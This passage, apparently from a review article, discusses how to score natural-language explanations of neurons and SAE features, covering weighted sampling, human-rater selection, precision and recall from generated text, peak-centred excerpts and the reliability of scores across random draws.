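With these weights, many features' scores fell almost to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less. The researchers distrust the weighted scores for two reasons. True firings are so rare that the scores heavily penalise even a low rate of false alarms, and an explanation that is too restrictive can still score well because a prediction of zero is almost always right.

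The weighting targets the right quantity, but 90 random tokens are far too few to estimate it. Most of these features fired on between 1 token in 1,000 and 1 in a million. A feature that fires on 1 token in 10,000 has less than a 1% chance of firing anywhere in the sample, so its weighted score depends almost entirely on text where it doesn't fire.

### Choosing images for human raters

Human ratings cost even more than predictions by a language model. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers $0.06 to check 15 images for a concept. At that rate, getting three ratings for every image in their test set would have cost about $600 for one neuron explanation. Earlier studies kept costs down by showing raters only the images that activated a neuron most, which measures only recall on the neuron's largest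 activations.

The team wanted the correlation, over all the images, between the neuron's activation and a label that records whether the concept is present. Standardising each number means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The correlation is the average product of the two standardised numbers. Images where this product is far from zero affect the average most, so they are the most useful ones to show.

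Nobody knows the label before a rater has given it, so SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, supplies a rough guess. The chance of selecting an image is then proportional to the size of the activation times the guess, with a small constant added so that every image has some chance. The estimate is

r ≈ (1/n) Σ (p/q) × activation × label

where n is the number of images drawn, p is an image's chance under uniform sampling, and q is its actual chance. Dividing by q is the same correction as in inverse-probability weighting.

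*Beyond Top Activations*, the 2026 conference version of this work, reports that the method needs about 13 times fewer images than uniform sampling for the same accuracy. The 2025 version reported about 30 times fewer. Sampling in proportion to the squared activation, without a model to guess the labels, also improved on uniform sampling.

These results come from image neurons, which are active far more often than SAE features. For the invented feature, even with perfect guesses for BROAD, 90 draws would contain on average 87 firing tokens, one false alarm and two other silent tokens. About 40% of samples would contain no false alarms, so BROAD would look like ALL. The selection rule is optimal only if the mean and spread of the labels are known, but false alarms lower a correlation mainly by increasing that spread. A scorer for sparse features would also need to oversample likely false alarms.

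Rater errors cause a similar problem. The raters were wrong about 13% of the time, so a concept that appears in 1 image in 1,000 would get about 130 false positives for each true one. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore use Bayes' rule to convert the ratings into a probability that the concept is present. Two yes answers raise a prior probability of 1% to only 31%, but they raise a SigLIP estimate of 50% to 98%. *Beyond Top Activations* reports that this step cut the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about three, bringing the total reduction to about 40-fold.

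The 2025 version used the method to compare five ways of explaining neurons, on 100 random neurons from each of two image models, at a total cost of $720. A one-concept version of Oikarinen and Weng's weighted lists did best, with an average correlation of 0.19, while the other four averaged between 0.12 and 0.16. Newer methods based on large language models did no better than older ones. The researchers think part of the reason is that the winning method fits a neuron's whole activation range, while the language models saw mainly strong activations and wrote explanations that were too specific. An evaluation using only the images that activate a neuron most strongly could not have detected the benefit of fitting the whole range.

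### Precision from generated text, recall from a corpus

Precision and recall don't require any silent tokens that the explanation correctly rejects, so measuring them separately avoids most of the cost. Recall needs only text on which the feature fires, and the recorded activations show where that is. Precision needs only text that fits the explanation, which a language model can write. The audit of OpenAI's best explanations in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* worked this way and combined the two into F1, which is

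F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With precision and recall measured on ordinary text, ALL has an F1 of 1, BROAD 0.67 and PEAK 0.18. Unlike balanced accuracy, F1 doesn't penalize broad explanations less when a feature is rare. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues show that doubling or halving the number of positive labels in a perfect explanation lowers F1 by a third, however often the feature activates.

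This form of F1 counts firings and ignores their strength, but its recall is easy to change. If recall is the share of summed activation that an explanation covers, PEAK's recall is 0.53 and its F1 is 0.69. If the activations are squared before they are summed, its F1 is 0.96. This design lets researchers choose the weighting openly, whereas a Pearson correlation always uses squares.

The design fails if it treats all text outside the generated examples as non-matching. Suppose a language model writes 20 sentences that fit "medical words", and the experimenter labels every sentence in an ordinary corpus as a non-match. Some of the corpus sentences contain "nurse" or "dose", so their labels are wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that any set of generated examples leaves out matching inputs.

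Some researchers avoid the problem by choosing scores that missing labels hardly affect, such as the average activation on matching text minus the average on everything else. But a score that missing labels don't affect cannot detect an explanation that is too narrow. On the invented feature's ordinary text, the difference between averages is 9.99 for PEAK, 1.9 for ALL and 0.95 for BROAD, so it favours the peaks even more strongly than the correlation does.

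Oikarinen and colleagues suggest using generated text only to measure precision, and measuring recall on existing text labeled by a model or human raters. A model could instead label all of the text, generated or not, which would supply the missing labels but bring back much of the cost.

### Excerpts cut at random offsets

Weights cannot correct for excerpts in which the peak's position is predictable. For example, the middle-token rule scored 0.73 on Neuronpedia's peak-centred excerpts. Chen removed this clue by cutting new 64-token windows from ordinary web text, with the peak equally likely to fall anywhere in the window. On these windows, the middle-token rule scored 0.003, and the best single position, chosen after seeing the answers, scored 0.015.

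Chen had also tried to fix this by joining four stored excerpts into one passage, but the peaks moved to the middle of each excerpt, and a rule that marked those four places still scored 0.50.

New windows also need newly computed activations, which can be wrong if the input lacks a special start marker. GPT-2 small, the subject model, treats the first token of any input unusually, and the SAE was trained on text that began with this marker. When Chen left the marker out, the first real word took its place and received most of the SAE's activation. The recomputed activations on the stored excerpts then had a median correlation of only 0.08 with Neuronpedia's values, compared with 0.98 when the marker was included.

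For 49 features, Chen compared Jev's simulation score on these windows with its score on the stored excerpts.

| Test | Jev's average correlation |
|---|---|
| Stored excerpts centred on the peak | 0.478 |
| Windows cut at random offsets | 0.331 |
| The same windows, with explanations shuffled between features | 0.013 |

Jev's score was lower on the new windows for 44 of the 49 features, but the features ranked similarly on both sets, with a Spearman correlation of 0.73. Chen had set a standard in advance for evidence that centring distorts the ranking, and the results did not meet it.

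The two sets differ in more than centring. The stored excerpts have 17 tokens and the new windows have 64, and only a fifth of the stored excerpts are silent, whereas half of the new windows are random text. False alarms therefore lower the score more on the new windows. If every active excerpt had exactly one firing token, a simulator that caught 80% of firings and gave false alarms on 1% of silent tokens would score 0.79 on the stored set and 0.55 on the new one. That 30% drop is about the same as Jev's, without any effect from centring.

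The joined passages averaged 74 tokens, and Jev scored 0.476 on them, so greater length alone does not seem to lower the score. But the passages kept both the high share of firing excerpts and the peaks in predictable places, so this result does not separate those two causes.

The new windows are also not a sample of the full activation distribution, since half of them were chosen because the feature fires in them. They remove the position clue but not this oversampling. An experimenter could use inverse-probability weights, which may add noise, or report the within-sequence correlation, which excludes credit for recognising the right passage.

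In fuzzing, the clue is in the marks. Chen's untested remedy is to copy the pattern of marks onto each silent excerpt from a randomly chosen firing excerpt of the same length for the same feature.

Chen also recommends publishing two comparison scores with every result, one from the best rule that ignores the explanation and one from the same scorer given shuffled explanations. These comparisons are informative even on the new windows. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, scored 0.194 with the real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones, so it was clearly using them, but it did no better than a rule given the best position for each feature, which scored 0.171. Jev beat that rule on 38 of the 49 features.

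The comparison matters most when researchers train a scorer on this kind of data. Chen trained a small model on stored excerpts to predict which tokens activate a feature, and it scored 0.526 on features it had not seen. The same model trained without explanations scored 0.438, so it could get most of that score from the excerpts alone. On the new windows, the score of the model trained with explanations fell to 0.193.

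### Scores that change with each random draw

Even with unbiased sampling, a feature's score may vary from one sample to the next if the samples are too small. Van der Ben and colleagues tested this by repeating the pipeline with new random draws of the examples in which each feature fires. They used about 250 features from each of two models and drew from 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens. A feature that fires on 1 token in 10,000 would fire only about 32 times in that much text.

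Their measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is how much one feature's score changes from draw to draw. Suppose two features score 0.8 and 0.4 in one draw and 0.7 and 0.3 in the next. The ICC is 0.94, because the gap between them persists. If they instead score 0.8 and 0.5 in the first draw and 0.4 and 0.7 in the second, both average 0.6 and there is no lasting difference between them. Van der Ben and colleagues call ICC values of 0.75 or more good and values below 0.5 poor.

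The last column of the table, calculated from their results, gives how many draws to average for a reliability of 0.75. The calculation assumes that draws are independent, in which case averaging n of them raises the reliability from ICC to n × ICC / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC).

| Score | ICC, Pythia-160M | ICC, Apertus-8B | Draws needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | −0.02 | −0.05 | No number is enough |
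| Detection | 0.18 | 0.07 | 14 and 40 |
| Fuzzing | 0.35 | 0.16 | 6 and 16 |

An estimated share of variance can be negative, even though the true share cannot. The calculation subtracts the differences between features that noise alone would produce, and the observed differences are sometimes smaller than that. In practice, a negative value means that the experiment found no lasting differences between features.

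For simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as two random selections would, so using a single draw to pick features for closer study would be almost the same as picking at random.

Averages over many features are much steadier, because the noise in individual scores partly cancels. But the differences researchers want to find between types of SAE are also small. In simulation on Pythia-160M, the choice of draw accounted for 59% of the variance in scores, and the type of SAE accounted for less than 7%.

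Chen's results are hard to reconcile with these. Chen compared halves of each set of excerpts and got split-half estimates of 0.93 and 0.89 for Jev's simulation scores, which suggests that features keep their order quite well even with few excerpts. The results may differ because Chen kept each explanation fixed, while a new draw in van der Ben and colleagues' study can give the explainer different examples and so change the explanation. If so, more test excerpts alone would not make the scores stable. But the explanations in that study stayed similar in wording, and the two studies used different SAEs and scorers, so the cause remains unclear.

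Choosing between explanations of the same feature takes more data than ranking features. Chen scored 105 published explanations of the 49 features, at least two for each. The best-scoring explanation differed between the stored excerpts and the new windows for 29% of features. It differed about as often between two halves of the same set, in 25% to 31% of cases. Ten windows per feature were therefore too few to identify the better explanation reliably, a problem separate from how the test weighted strong and weak activations.
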